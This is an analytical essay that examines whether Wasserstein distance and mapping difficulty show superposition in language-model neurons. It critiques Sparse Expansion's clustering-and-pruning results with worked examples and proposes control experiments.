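By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately Gaussian if no small group of them dominates. A neuron's pre-activation is roughly such a sum, because each feature adds its strength multiplied by its overlap with the neuron's weights. A neuron that mixes many independent features of similar influence should therefore have a low Wasserstein distance (WD) from a Gaussian.

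The definition of WD is simple enough to calculate how low. Suppose that a neuron responds to one feature, which is present at a fixed strength on half of all inputs. The standardised output is then always −1 or 1. Pairing the sorted outputs with sorted Gaussian values matches −1 with the lower half of the Gaussian and 1 with the upper half, so for a standard Gaussian variable $Z$,

$$\mathrm{WD}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,|Z|-1\,\big|\approx 0.535.$$

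With $n$ such features of equal weight, the output has $n+1$ possible values, spaced $2/\sqrt n$ apart after standardisation. Computing WD pairs each value with a slice of the Gaussian about as wide as that spacing. Points in a slice are on average a quarter of its width from its middle, so WD is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

| Independent features of equal weight | WD |
|---|---|
| 1, present on half of inputs | 0.535 |
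| 10, each present on half of inputs | 0.16 |
| 100, each present on half of inputs | 0.050 |
| 1, present on 1% of inputs | 0.847 |
| 100, each present on 1% of inputs | 0.32 |
| 3,500, each present on 1% of inputs | 0.05 |

In Llama-2-7B, the entangled neuron that Sawmya and colleagues use as an example had a WD of 0.524, close to the value for one balanced feature. The random neuron had a WD of 0.050, close to the value for a hundred. The match illustrates the scale of WD but isn't evidence about either neuron, because very different distributions can have the same WD. Real outputs also vary within each group of inputs. If a balanced feature splits the outputs into two bell curves whose centres are four standard deviations apart, WD is only about 0.20.

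The lower half of the table is more compatible with superposition. Superposition works best for rare features, and a sum of rare features approaches a Gaussian slowly as more are added. If a neuron read a hundred features, each present on 1% of inputs, only one would be active at a time on average, and the neuron's WD would be well above that of an ordinary neuron. About 35 would have to be active at once for WD to fall to 0.05. So a neuron with a high WD could still read many features, though the high WD suggests that few of them have much influence on its output for any one input.

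### Why most directions look alike

A second result leads to a similar expectation without treating the neuron as a sum of features. A neuron's weighted sum is a one-dimensional projection of its input, which reduces a point in thousands of dimensions to its position along one line. In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984), Diaconis and Freedman proved that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gave a quantitative version for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

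The conditions concern the data. Take two independent inputs $X$ and $\tilde X$, each with $q$ entries and scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. As $q$ grows, the theorem requires

$$\frac{\lVert X\rVert^2}{q}\to 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{X\cdot\tilde X}{q}\to 0.$$

In other words, nearly all inputs must have the same length, and nearly all pairs must be close to perpendicular. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) showed in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. For inputs with independent entries, the conditions fail if a single entry keeps a fixed share of the total variation no matter how many entries there are.

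If the lengths vary, most projections are instead a mixture of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. Dümbgen and Zerial give an example that resembles sparse features. It has a very large number of coordinates, each usually zero, and the number active on a given input follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. When $\lambda=1$, 37% of inputs have no active coordinates, so every neuron outputs exactly zero on them. A neuron with random weights then has a WD of about 0.25, compared with only about 0.05 when $\lambda=4$.

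Every feature in this example has its own axis, so there is no superposition. WD can still be five times as high as for the ordinary neuron in Llama-2-7B. WD depends on how many features are active together, and hardly at all on how many the layer can represent.

The theorem is about random directions, so it applies best to an untrained model. It helps explain why all the neurons that Sawmya and colleagues followed in one layer of Pythia-1.4B had nearly Gaussian outputs at the start of training. If most directions still give a bell curve after training, a neuron with a high WD has learned an unusual direction, one along which the inputs have visible structure. That structure could be a single common property or a complicated mixture.

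Dümbgen and Zerial also warn against concluding that data are Gaussian because several projections look Gaussian. Similarly, a low WD doesn't show that a neuron is simple. The many neurons with bell-shaped outputs could each be adding up hundreds of features, which makes them better candidates for heavy mixing than the Wasserstein neurons. Or each could track a single feature whose strength follows a bell curve.

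### When irregular means simple

Other researchers have used departures from a Gaussian to look for single sources instead of mixtures. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) explains a method for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. Each recording is a weighted sum of the voices. A sum of two independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than either signal alone, so the method looks for the combination of recordings that is least Gaussian. Under the method's assumptions, that combination is one of the voices.

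By this argument, a high WD in a neuron would be a reason to suspect one dominant feature. But the argument assumes that the sources are independent. Its simplest form also assumes that they have identical distributions and that there are no more sources than recordings. Superposition violates the last assumption because there are more features than dimensions. A neuron then generally cannot respond to one feature and be perpendicular to all the others, so even the least Gaussian direction may mix several features.

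Language-model researchers have drawn the same conclusion from irregular outputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used 100 million tokens of text to look for neurons that were active on the same inputs in every copy. In one medium-sized copy, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met their threshold.

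These "universal" neurons had highly skewed pre-activations, with negative values on most tokens and very large positive values on a few. They also had high kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's variation comes from extreme values. Gurnee and colleagues say they would expect this of a neuron that activates only when one specific feature is present. The universal neurons also usually had a clear interpretation. The other neurons typically had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian.

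*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* applies a similar idea to a neuron's weights. It compares a neuron's weight vector with the direction for every token in the vocabulary and calculates the kurtosis of the resulting scores. In Llama-2-7B, neurons that earlier researchers linked to single concepts had a median kurtosis at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers. The comparison is partly circular, because those researchers found the neurons by looking for clear patterns in the same vocabulary scores.

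The paper's method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions with higher kurtosis. Descriptions of these directions were better than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features at predicting what activates the neuron. However, a non-Gaussian direction is not necessarily meaningful. A standard algorithm for independent component analysis also looks for such directions, but it did no better than chance on Gemma-2.

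Neither study measured WD, and the neurons they examined may be quite different from Wasserstein neurons. Universal neurons usually had large weights, whereas Wasserstein neurons in Pythia had slightly smaller weights than average. Kurtosis is also sensitive to different irregularities than WD is. Suppose a neuron's output is Gaussian except on one token in 10,000, where it is 30 standard deviations from the mean. Its kurtosis would be about 71, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, but its WD would be less than 0.04. These studies therefore don't show that Wasserstein neurons have one meaning each, but they support reading an irregular distribution as a sign of simplicity at least as well as other evidence supports the opposite reading.

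### A histogram contains no angles

More fundamentally, a histogram of a single neuron's outputs cannot show superposition, because superposition concerns the angles between feature directions and the outputs carry no information about those angles.

Write $a_i=w\cdot v_i$ for the neuron's overlap with feature $i$, so that its output is $\sum_i a_i f_i$. Now imagine a larger layer in which every feature has its own axis $e_i$, and give a neuron the weights

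$$w'=\sum_i a_i e_i .$$

The new neuron's overlap with feature $i$ is again $a_i$. It has the same output as the original neuron on every input, so it has the same histogram and the same WD. Therefore, any output distribution that arises with superposition can also arise without it.

A real model may still use superposition, because the larger layer needs more dimensions, but the argument shows that evidence for it has to come from something other than the outputs of one neuron. Mapping difficulty (MD) at least uses the distances between inputs, which do depend on the angles between feature directions.

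### Two factors in mapping difficulty

The length of a neuron's weight vector and the distance between two inputs limit the gap between the neuron's outputs for those inputs. But MD divides this gap by the neuron's median output gap, so a neuron can have a high MD either because it separates close inputs well or because most of its outputs are bunched together.

A rearrangement of the formula separates these two contributions. Write $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ for the differences within a pair of inputs and the corresponding pair of outputs, and $N_x$ for the largest distance between inputs. Then

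$$\mathrm{MD}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}|\Delta y|}{\operatorname{median}|\Delta y|}\;\times\;\frac{N_x\,\operatorname{mean}\!\big(|\Delta y|/\lVert\Delta x\rVert\big)}{\operatorname{mean}|\Delta y|}.$$

The first factor depends only on the shape of the output distribution, as WD does. The second shows whether large output gaps tend to occur between close inputs, which is what MD is supposed to detect. If all pairs of inputs were equally far apart, the second factor would be the same for every neuron in the layer, and MD would measure only shape.

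Three simple distributions show how the first factor relates to WD:

| Distribution of outputs | WD | Mean gap divided by median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 1.18 |
| Two equal bell curves, four standard deviations apart | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| Two bell curves ten standard deviations apart, one with 90% of outputs and the other with 10% | 0.52 | 2.24 |

In the last row, one property, present on a tenth of all tokens, shifts the output by ten times its usual spread. This shift is enough to reach the WD of the entangled neuron in Llama-2-7B. It would also make MD 1.9 times as high as for a Gaussian neuron, even if the second factor were the same for both. Neither result requires the neuron to be especially good at separating similar inputs or any features to be in superposition.

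The middle row shows that a high WD does not always raise MD. Two equal groups of outputs give a higher WD than a Gaussian but a slightly lower first factor, so the definitions don't guarantee that the two measures agree. They are likely to agree if most irregular neurons have lopsided distributions, with many outputs close together and a minority far away.

Sawmya and colleagues' example neuron seems to be of this kind, since they found its mean output gap was much higher than its median gap. They divided by the median partly for this reason, but this difference also makes the first factor large.

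Part of the correlation between WD and MD therefore probably comes from how the measures are defined. In the scatter plots for the Pythia neurons, some fairly similar inputs had very different outputs, which suggests that the second factor matters too. Neither Sawmya and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues report the two factors separately. Reporting them separately would need no new data and would show how much of the correlation reflects the treatment of similar inputs.

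### How far the two measures agree

Kong and colleagues did check whether skewness or kurtosis could explain the relationship. In each of the 32 gate projections of Llama 3.1 8B, they ranked the neurons by WD, by MD, by the size of the skewness (which they call asymmetry) and by the size of the excess kurtosis, meaning how far the kurtosis is from 3. They then compared the top 1% on each list using the Jaccard index,

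$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 0 if the lists have no neurons in common and 1 if they are identical. The top 1% is about 143 neurons per layer, of which two unrelated rankings would share only one or two.

| Rankings compared | Jaccard index across layers | Neurons in common, out of 143 |
|---|---|---|
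| WD and MD | 0.673–0.833 | 115–130 |
| WD and asymmetry | 0.243–0.529 | 56–99 |
| WD and kurtosis | 0.083–0.283 | 22–63 |
| MD and asymmetry | 0.197–0.563 | 47–103 |
| MD and kurtosis | 0.051–0.294 | 14–65 |

In every layer, WD and MD agreed more closely than any other pair, so WD is a good substitute for MD when choosing the most extreme neurons. The original correlation came from one layer of Pythia, and this result extends it to all the gate projections of a newer model.

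The comparison with skewness and kurtosis does not settle how much of the agreement between WD and MD comes from shape. Skewness and kurtosis depend on the third and fourth powers of the distance from the mean, so a few extreme outputs can determine their values. WD and the ratio of the mean gap to the median gap depend more on where most of the outputs lie. The low agreement with kurtosis mainly rules out that WD and MD just detect rare outliers. The overlap with skewness is far above chance, as one would expect if many of these neurons have lopsided distributions. The most relevant comparison, between WD and the first factor of MD, is missing.

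The overlap also makes one check on the grammar results less informative. When Kong and colleagues selected Llama's neurons by MD instead of WD, at least 115 of the 143 chosen in each layer were the same, so we would expect similar results.

### Counting the bumps

If each feature produced its own bump in the histogram, counting the bumps would be a more direct test than WD. Sawmya and colleagues did something similar in the second up projection of Pythia-1.4B. They fitted mixtures of one to sixteen Gaussians to each neuron's output distribution and chose the number of Gaussians with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters.

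They then compared this number with how much the neuron gained from Sparse Expansion, their method of clustering a layer's inputs and pruning a separate copy of the weights for each cluster. To measure the gain, they divided the error in the neuron's outputs with a single pruned copy by the error with a separate copy for each cluster. If clustering helps by separating features, and each feature has its own bump, neurons with more bumps should gain more.

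The number of Gaussians explained at most 0.1% of the variation in the gains ($R^2\leq 0.001$). WD predicted the gains better than the number of Gaussians, the average size of the outputs, or their variance did.

This counts against the simplest version of the superposition account, in which an entangled neuron's histogram shows several features as separate bumps. It is weaker evidence against the idea that several features affect the neuron, because the number of bumps is a poor guide to the number of features. Ten on/off features with suitable weights can produce 1,024 separate values, while a hundred features with equal weights blend into one bell curve. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives some support for treating a histogram as a mixture of bell curves. It reports roughly Gaussian activations in GPT-2 within single text categories, which are not the same as features.

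The count also doesn't measure how far apart the Gaussians are. The lopsided distribution with a WD of 0.52 needs only two, while a single bump with a slightly unusual shape may need several. With enough data, BIC can favor adding a Gaussian that barely improves the fit. Each extra Gaussian adds three parameters, but with 100,000 tokens, raising the average log-likelihood per token by as little as 0.0002 is enough to justify it. So the count may mostly reflect fine details of the curve that have little to do with how well the neuron survives pruning.

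### One strong feature among a thousand

Real features are neither equal nor independent, which gives Sawmya and colleagues a good reply to the argument from the central limit theorem. Suppose a neuron responds to 1,000 independent features, each present on half of all inputs. If they all have the same weight, WD is about 0.016. If one of them moves the output a hundred times as far as each of the others, it dominates the distribution and WD is about 0.31, even though the neuron still responds to 1,000 features.

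The formulas for kurtosis that Hyvärinen and Oja give lead to a useful way of expressing this. For independent features that would each have the same kurtosis on their own, the mixture is as far from a Gaussian, by that measure, as an equal mixture of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^4}$$

features, where $a_i$ is now the size of each feature's effect on the output. For the unequal neuron above, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.2. Features that occur together have a similar effect. If a hundred features always appeared at the same time, the neuron's output would have only two values, as if there were a single feature.

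So a neuron with a high WD may respond to many features, and the statistical argument cannot show that it has only one meaning. But in this reply, the irregular shape comes from a few strong features, or from groups of features that behave like a single feature. The many weak features that superposition theory would add make the distribution more Gaussian.

Sawmya and colleagues proposed WD as a sign that a neuron has a difficult task, not as a count of features, and their pruning results support that use. But the shape of the distribution is not evidence that crowded features cause the difficulty, since one strong feature active on a tenth of tokens produces the same WD.

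A direct test would be to find the single property of the input that best predicts a Wasserstein neuron's output, subtract its effect and recalculate WD. If WD fell to the level of an ordinary neuron, that property would be enough to explain the shape. If WD stayed high after the effects of dozens of properties were subtracted, many features would have to be involved, although their directions might still be perpendicular.

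## What clustering a neuron's inputs separates

A histogram pools all of a neuron's inputs. If a Wasserstein neuron's irregular outputs come from several kinds of input that it responds to differently, the outputs for each kind should have a simpler distribution. Sawmya and colleagues sorted the inputs this way using Sparse Expansion, which reduced the damage from pruning, most of all in Wasserstein neurons. They conclude that Sparse Expansion disentangles the neurons' features.

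### How Sparse Expansion works

Sparse Expansion treats each linear layer of the feed-forward blocks in turn:

1. Run sample text through the model and collect the vectors that reach the layer.
2. Shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which they vary most and keeps only their positions along those directions. This step is optional and mainly makes the next one faster.
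3. Divide the vectors into clusters, usually 16, with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of 16 centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes.
4. Copy the layer's weight matrix once per cluster, and prune each copy with SparseGPT using only that cluster's inputs. Each pruned copy is an expert.

When the model processes new text, each input goes through the same PCA, and only the expert with the nearest centre computes the output. An earlier version of the paper, *Sparse Expansion and Neuronal Disentanglement* (2024), explains that the up and gate projections share one choice of expert, while the down projection has its own. With 16 clusters for each choice, a feed-forward block has 256 possible combinations of experts. The experts are not retrained, so each contains its own version of every original neuron, and one can follow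 a single neuron across all of them.

K-means groups a layer's inputs without considering what any neuron does with them, and all the neurons in the layer share the resulting clusters. In Llama-2-7B, 16 clusters serve about 22,000 neurons in the up and gate projections. A property that matters greatly to one neuron will hardly affect the clusters if it accounts for little of the overall difference between inputs.

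*DUNE* (2026) describes a method that fits clusters to a single neuron. It replaces the neuron with several subunits, one per cluster, and divides the incoming weights among them. If a weight matters much more to some subunits than to the others, it goes to those subunits. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally. Clusters fitted to one neuron are better evidence of what that neuron mixes than layer-wide clusters, which Sawmya and colleagues used for all their results.

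### What the pruning algorithm takes from each cluster

SparseGPT uses the inputs only through the matrix

$$H=XX^{\top},$$

where each column of $X$ is one input. The entry of $H$ in row $i$ and column $j$ adds up the product of input entries $i$ and $j$ over all the inputs. $H$ therefore records how large each entry tends to be and which entries tend to rise and fall together. As Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, point out, it depends only on the layer's inputs and is the same for every neuron.

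The algorithm needs $H$ to estimate how much harm removing a weight would do. If it removes weight $w_m$ and adjusts the neuron's other weights in the best possible way, the squared error in the output is

$$\varepsilon_m=\frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}.$$

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each with a mean of zero and an average square of 1. If the inputs are uncorrelated, removing a weight of 1 causes an average squared error of 1, and changing the other weight can't reduce it. If their correlation is 0.9, raising the other weight by 0.9 reduces the error to 0.19.

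Two entries in a neuron's input may be unrelated across all text but closely related within one cluster. Removing one of their two weights then does little harm in an expert for that cluster, but more in a single pruned copy used for all text. The choice of which weights to keep and how to adjust them is also made separately for each expert.

To save time, SparseGPT works through the columns of the weight matrix from left to right and adjusts only the weights it has not yet reached. *ROSE* (2026) improves on SparseGPT by changing this order, and *SpenseGPT* (2026) also builds on the same error estimate, so SparseGPT is no longer the strongest baseline. This matters little for the question of what the clusters separate, because Sparse Expansion and its baseline both prune with SparseGPT.

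### One neuron spread over sixteen experts

The clearest demonstration uses the two neurons from Llama-2-7B, one ordinary (WD 0.050) and one entangled (WD 0.524). At 90% sparsity, Sparse Expansion improved the accuracy of the ordinary neuron's outputs by 18% and the entangled neuron's by 77%. These percentages come from dividing the root-mean-square error before clustering by the error after it, so the error fell by 15% for the ordinary neuron (a ratio of 1.18) and by 43% for the entangled neuron (a ratio of 1.77).

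The experts for the ordinary neuron all produced outputs in much the same range, while those for the entangled neuron covered different parts of the output distribution, especially the parts far from its peak. So k-means had separated some groups of inputs for which the entangled neuron gives clearly different values.

Sawmya and colleagues then calculated WD and MD within each cluster for the neurons in the second up projection of Pythia-1.4B and averaged each measure across clusters, giving larger clusters more weight.

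| Neurons | Share whose WD fell | Median fall in WD | Share whose MD fell | Median fall in MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by original WD | 98% | 42% | 96% | 9% |
| All neurons in the layer | 68% | 19% | 70% | 2% |

Splitting a neuron's outputs can make them less Gaussian, which raises their WD. Cutting a perfect bell curve at its mean, for example, leaves two lopsided halves, each with a WD of about 0.19. This may be why WD rose for some neurons that started with a low WD. But WD fell for nearly all the Wasserstein neurons, so their clusters probably match real groups in their inputs.

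However, part of the fall may come from pruning. Sparse Expansion both clusters the inputs and prunes the weights, and pruning alone makes the outputs of Wasserstein neurons more Gaussian. Measuring the original, unpruned neuron on each cluster would isolate the effect of clustering.

A lower WD within a cluster also doesn't mean that a neuron has become more specialised. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons in trained mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and linked this to routers that send each expert a restricted range of tokens. Unlike those neurons, the ones in Sparse Expansion could not specialise during training, so any simplicity in their outputs comes from the narrower range of inputs or the removed weights.

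### Gains for the whole model

Better outputs from individual neurons also made the whole model better at predicting text. The table shows perplexity on Wikitext-2 for three sizes of Llama 2. In the "2:4" pattern, two of every four consecutive weights are zero, which lets some graphics chips run faster. "3-bit" means the method also rounds the remaining weights to three bits each.

| Pruning | Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
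|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 5.12 | 4.57 | 3.32 |
| 50% | SparseGPT | 5.71 | 5.05 | 3.90 |
| 50% | Sparse Expansion | 5.58 | 4.97 | 3.88 |
| 2:4 | SparseGPT | 6.98 | 5.99 | 4.80 |
| 2:4 | Sparse Expansion | 6.45 | 5.63 | 4.67 |
| 2:4 and 3-bit | SparseGPT | 13.08 | 6.51 | 5.26 |
| 2:4 and 3-bit | Sparse Expansion | 7.08 | 5.99 | 5.06 |

(SparseGPT's 5.71 for the smallest model is lower than the 6.22 in the experiment on protecting Wasserstein neurons, which required every neuron to have the same sparsity.)

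Sparse Expansion did better in every comparison, but often only slightly. At 50% sparsity, it undid 21% of the damage from removing weights in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. In Llama-2-7B, its advantage grew with sparsity, as expected if clustering helps most when each neuron has few weights left.

The clusters come from Wikipedia text, but they also helped on other tasks. Llama-3.2-1B at 50% sparsity scored 35.8% with Sparse Expansion and 31.6% with SparseGPT on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. The unpruned model scored 54.0%.

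Sawmya and colleagues also varied the number of experts in Llama-2-7B from 2 to 32. Two experts helped very little, but each doubling after that lowered perplexity by about the same amount. If the inputs fell into distinct groups, one might expect the gains to level off once k-means had separated them all. The gains had not leveled off by 32 experts. That could mean that a layer's inputs form many more than 32 groups, or that they vary continuously and k-means is dividing them into ever smaller regions.

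Individual neurons varied more. In the Pythia layer, Wasserstein neurons gained much more than average as the number of experts rose, while some groups of neurons gained very little from having more than eight.

### One feature is enough

All the main results for single neurons can arise in a layer that represents only one feature. Let each input be

$$x=10\,b\,v+g.$$

Here $b$ is 1 when the feature is present, which is on a tenth of inputs, and 0 otherwise. The feature's direction $v$ has length 1 and is spread evenly over all 2,048 entries of the vector. $g$ is independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every entry. There is no superposition, since there is only one feature and the vector has 2,048 dimensions.

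If a neuron's weight vector is $v$, its output is 10 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, plus standard Gaussian noise. Its outputs form the lopsided pair of bell curves from the discussion of mapping difficulty, with a WD of 0.52. Splitting the inputs by whether the feature is present leaves one bell curve in each group, so WD falls to zero. The inputs' variance is 10 along $v$ and 1 in every other direction, so PCA would make $v$ the first component, and a clustering algorithm would have a good chance of finding this split.

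The same neuron is also hard to prune and gains a lot from separate experts. If a pruned copy keeps a fraction $s$ of the weights and adjusts them in the best way, its average squared error is

$$\frac{(1+q)(1-s)}{1+qs},$$

where $q$ is the average of $(10b)^2$ over the inputs it has to handle. The table gives the errors for copies that keep a tenth of the weights.

| Inputs the copy handles | $q$ | Average squared error |
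|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 | 4.95 |
| Only those without the feature | 0 | 0.90 |
| Only those with the feature | 100 | 8.26 |
| Two experts together, weighted by number of inputs | | 1.64 |

One copy has a root-mean-square error of 2.22, and the two experts together have an error of 1.28, a 74% improvement by Sawmya and colleagues' measure. A neuron with weights perpendicular to $v$ has perfectly Gaussian outputs, and for it the same two experts typically barely improve on one copy.

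The close match to the 77% in Llama-2-7B is partly luck, since real neurons are more complicated and Sparse Expansion used 16 experts there. But the example reproduces the same pattern, in which an irregular neuron prunes badly, the experts cover different parts of its distribution, and the gain is much larger than for an ordinary neuron.

A single pruned copy has to detect the feature from a tenth of the input's entries. Two experts do better because the router (the step that chooses the expert) has already detected the feature using every entry. Each expert then only has to supply roughly the right constant for its group, plus whatever it can recover of the noise. Some of what looks like disentanglement is therefore computation that has moved from the neuron to the router. Sawmya and colleagues include the overhead of routing when they compare the efficiency of whole models, but comparing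 one neuron's error before and after clustering does not measure how much computation has moved.

Research on simpler networks suggests that a strong link between a neuron and a cluster can even be a sign that the neuron has a single meaning. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) examined feed-forward networks whose inputs come in clusters. In a substantial fraction of the active neurons, the weights line up with the average input of one cluster and with the direction that predicts the answer in that cluster. Many of these neurons respond mainly to inputs from that cluster. Sorting such a neuron's inputs by cluster would separate its outputs neatly, even though the neuron responds mainly to one kind of input.

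These results don't show whether real Wasserstein neurons depend on one feature or several. A neuron that responded to a dozen features could also have a lower WD and a smaller error after clustering.

### Why mapping difficulty barely falls

The median fall for Wasserstein neurons was 42% in WD but only 9% in MD, the more direct measure of how a neuron treats similar inputs.

The two percentages have different scales. WD is zero for a perfect bell curve, but MD is never close to zero for a realistic neuron. In the one-feature example, nearly all pairs of inputs are about 64 units apart, whether or not they differ in the feature. MD therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio of the mean output gap to the median, which falls from 2.24 to 1.18 when the split is perfect. So the same split lowers WD by 100% and MD by 47%.

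The split may also be imperfect. If 42% of inputs are in clusters that separate the feature cleanly, and the rest are in clusters as mixed as the original data, the average WD falls by 42%, as it did for the typical Wasserstein neuron, and the average MD falls by about 20%. MD actually fell by less than half that much, so the scale of the two measures probably explains only part of why it fell less than WD.

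K-means probably explains the rest, because it keeps similar inputs together. Two words with nearly the same vector, such as "the" and "for" in the earlier example, would probably end up in the same cluster, and the same expert would still have to separate them. The pairs that k-means splits tend to be far apart, and it was already easy to give those different outputs.

Narrower clusters don't help either if MD is recalculated from scratch in each one, because its formula rescales both inputs and outputs. MD stays the same if every distance between inputs halves and every gap between outputs shrinks to a third.

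This suggests that clustering removes much of the irregular shape of a neuron's distribution but leaves most of its difficult distinctions in place. By Sawmya and colleagues' definition, the neurons would still be entangled. The result also limits the use of WD as a substitute for MD. Kong and colleagues found that the two measures track each other closely across neurons, but an intervention that lowers one may not lower the other equally.

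Counting how many pairs of similar inputs end up in different clusters would show whether clustering separates them. For each Wasserstein neuron, the count would cover the pairs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between the inputs. If most of these pairs stay together, the gains in accuracy must come from something other than separating similar inputs.

### Counting features with PCA

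Sawmya and colleagues also tried to estimate how many features each cluster contains. They applied PCA to the inputs and counted the components needed to account for 90% of the variance, which they called "effective features". In Pythia-1.4B, clustering lowered the average count for every weight matrix in the feed-forward blocks.

They then pruned the model to 80% sparsity and compared the number of components in each cluster with the error of its expert. Clusters with more components had a higher minimum error. On a log-log plot, the lowest errors formed a straight line, which they describe as a frontier. They found another frontier for the improvement over SparseGPT, where the maximum gain was larger in clusters with fewer components, up to a point. They attribute these patterns to every expert keeping the same number of weights, so that an expert with fewer features to handle has more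 weights for each. They present the frontiers as real-world counterparts to the theoretical bounds on computation in superposition.

PCA cannot count features in superposition because it never finds more components than the vector has entries. If three features form a triangle in two dimensions, PCA would find at most two components.

The 90% threshold adds to the problem because it favours common features. A feature present on half of inputs contributes as much variance as 2,500 equally strong features that each appear on one input in 10,000. Rare features, which are the most likely to share dimensions, are therefore also the most likely to fall in the 10% of variance that the count leaves out.

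Fewer components should mean smaller errors, for a simple algebraic reason. If a cluster's inputs all lie in a space of $k$ dimensions, some $k$ entries of the input determine all the others exactly, so any neuron can compute its output on that cluster from those $k$ entries alone. An up projection in Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 inputs, so a neuron at 80% sparsity keeps about 410 weights. If a cluster's inputs occupied no more than 410 dimensions, the best possible pruned neuron would make no error on that cluster, whatever its original weights and whatever the inputs meant.

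Real clusters only approximate this, since 10% of their variance lies outside the counted components. But the argument predicts the direction of both of Sawmya and colleagues' findings without assuming superposition. It applies to any weighted sum, so it also explains why nearly every neuron in the models gained from Sparse Expansion, which Sawmya and colleagues interpret as a sign that every neuron is entangled to some extent.

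Cluster size can also affect the count. A thousand inputs have at most 1,000 components, even in a layer with 2,048 dimensions. Small clusters will therefore seem to have fewer features than large ones, and their experts can fit their few inputs more closely during pruning. Comparing clusters with random samples of the same size would show how much cluster size contributes.

### Sixteen experts have more weights than one layer

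Sparse Expansion and SparseGPT use the same number of weights for each input, but Sparse Expansion stores more in total. At 90% sparsity, each of its experts keeps a tenth of the original weights, so sixteen experts together store 1.6 times as many weights as the unpruned layer.

| Sparsity of each expert | Weights used per input, relative to the original layer | Weights stored in 16 experts, relative to the original layer |
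|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.8 |

These figures exclude the router and the record of which weights are zero. At 90% sparsity, the original layer would take up less space than the experts and make no errors. Sawmya and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "likely not practically implementable without further optimizations" to address its memory use.

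Speed depends on the weights used per input, and the method does well on that measure. With 2:4 sparsity and four-bit weights, the largest layer timed ran 4.8 times as fast as the original, including the time for routing.

The total information in the weights matters more for superposition, because the theory is about how much a layer needs to compute a given set of features. Sixteen pruned copies of a neuron may together contain more information than the original, so their success is weak evidence of how many weights the neuron's features require.

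A fair comparison would hold the total number of stored weights constant, for example by comparing four experts at 95% sparsity with one copy at 80%. Even if the experts had a lower error in that comparison, it would not show that a neuron has several features. In the one-feature example, the two experts have an error of 1.28. A single copy with a fifth of the weights, which stores as much as both experts combined, has an error of 1.71, or 34% higher. The experts do better mainly because of the router.

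### Controls that could decide the question

Sawmya and colleagues don't report a comparison with equal storage in either version of their paper. They also don't report either of two other controls that would test what the clusters themselves contribute.

In one of them, each expert would receive the inputs from one randomly cut region of the input space. Four random planes, for example, divide the space into up to 16 regions, each containing inputs that are somewhat alike. Completely random groups would be a weaker test, because each would resemble the whole sample. SparseGPT would then produce nearly identical experts, which would surely do no better than a single copy. If experts for the random regions gained nearly as much as experts for the k-means clusters, then any narrowing of the inputs would help, and the gains would not be evidence of separate features.

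The other control would assign experts by token, dividing the vocabulary into 16 groups and sending each group to its own expert. Early in a model, the vector for "the" may depend mostly on the word itself and very little on its context. If this control worked as well as k-means, the clusters would mainly be separating words, and Sparse Expansion would have found little about features that depend on meaning or context.

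Of the closest existing studies, inneratom-ai compared k-means with a trained router, but measured how selective the neurons were rather than how well they survived pruning. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) holds the number of nonzero weights constant and tests random splits, but it splits the neurons' weights rather than their inputs.

### The reply from equal budgets

Sawmya and colleagues give good evidence that storing more weights is not the only reason Sparse Expansion works. Every neuron in a layer gets the same number of copies and the same clusters, yet Wasserstein neurons gain more than the rest. The researchers also pruned and expanded only selected neurons in Llama-3-8B, and the model recovered much more of its performance when these were Wasserstein neurons than when they were chosen at random. But pruning the random neurons had done little harm, so there was less performance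 to recover.

The difference also appears in the error of individual neurons, each measured against its own baseline. In Pythia-1.4B and Llama-2-7B, neurons with a high WD tended to improve more, and the gap was larger at 90% sparsity than at 80%. Extra storage alone cannot explain this, since it was equally available to all the neurons.

The outputs of Wasserstein neurons depend more than those of other neurons on which group an input belongs to, and clustering exploits this difference. But the same difference appears in the one-feature example, where the entangled neuron gains 74% and the ordinary neuron gains almost nothing on the same budget. The number of groups a neuron needs would be better evidence about superposition. If clusters are fitted to one neuron at a time, as in *DUNE*, a neuron that depends on a single on/off property should get nearly all of its gain from two groups, while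 one that mixes many unrelated properties should keep improving as the number of groups grows.

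## Whether the separated inputs differ in meaning

Sawmya and colleagues did not label the clusters in Sparse Expansion, so their results don't show whether an entangled neuron's inputs differ in meaning between clusters. Two clusters could both contain commas, for example. The neuron would be polysemantic only if the clusters contained unrelated inputs, such as dates in one and dogs in another.

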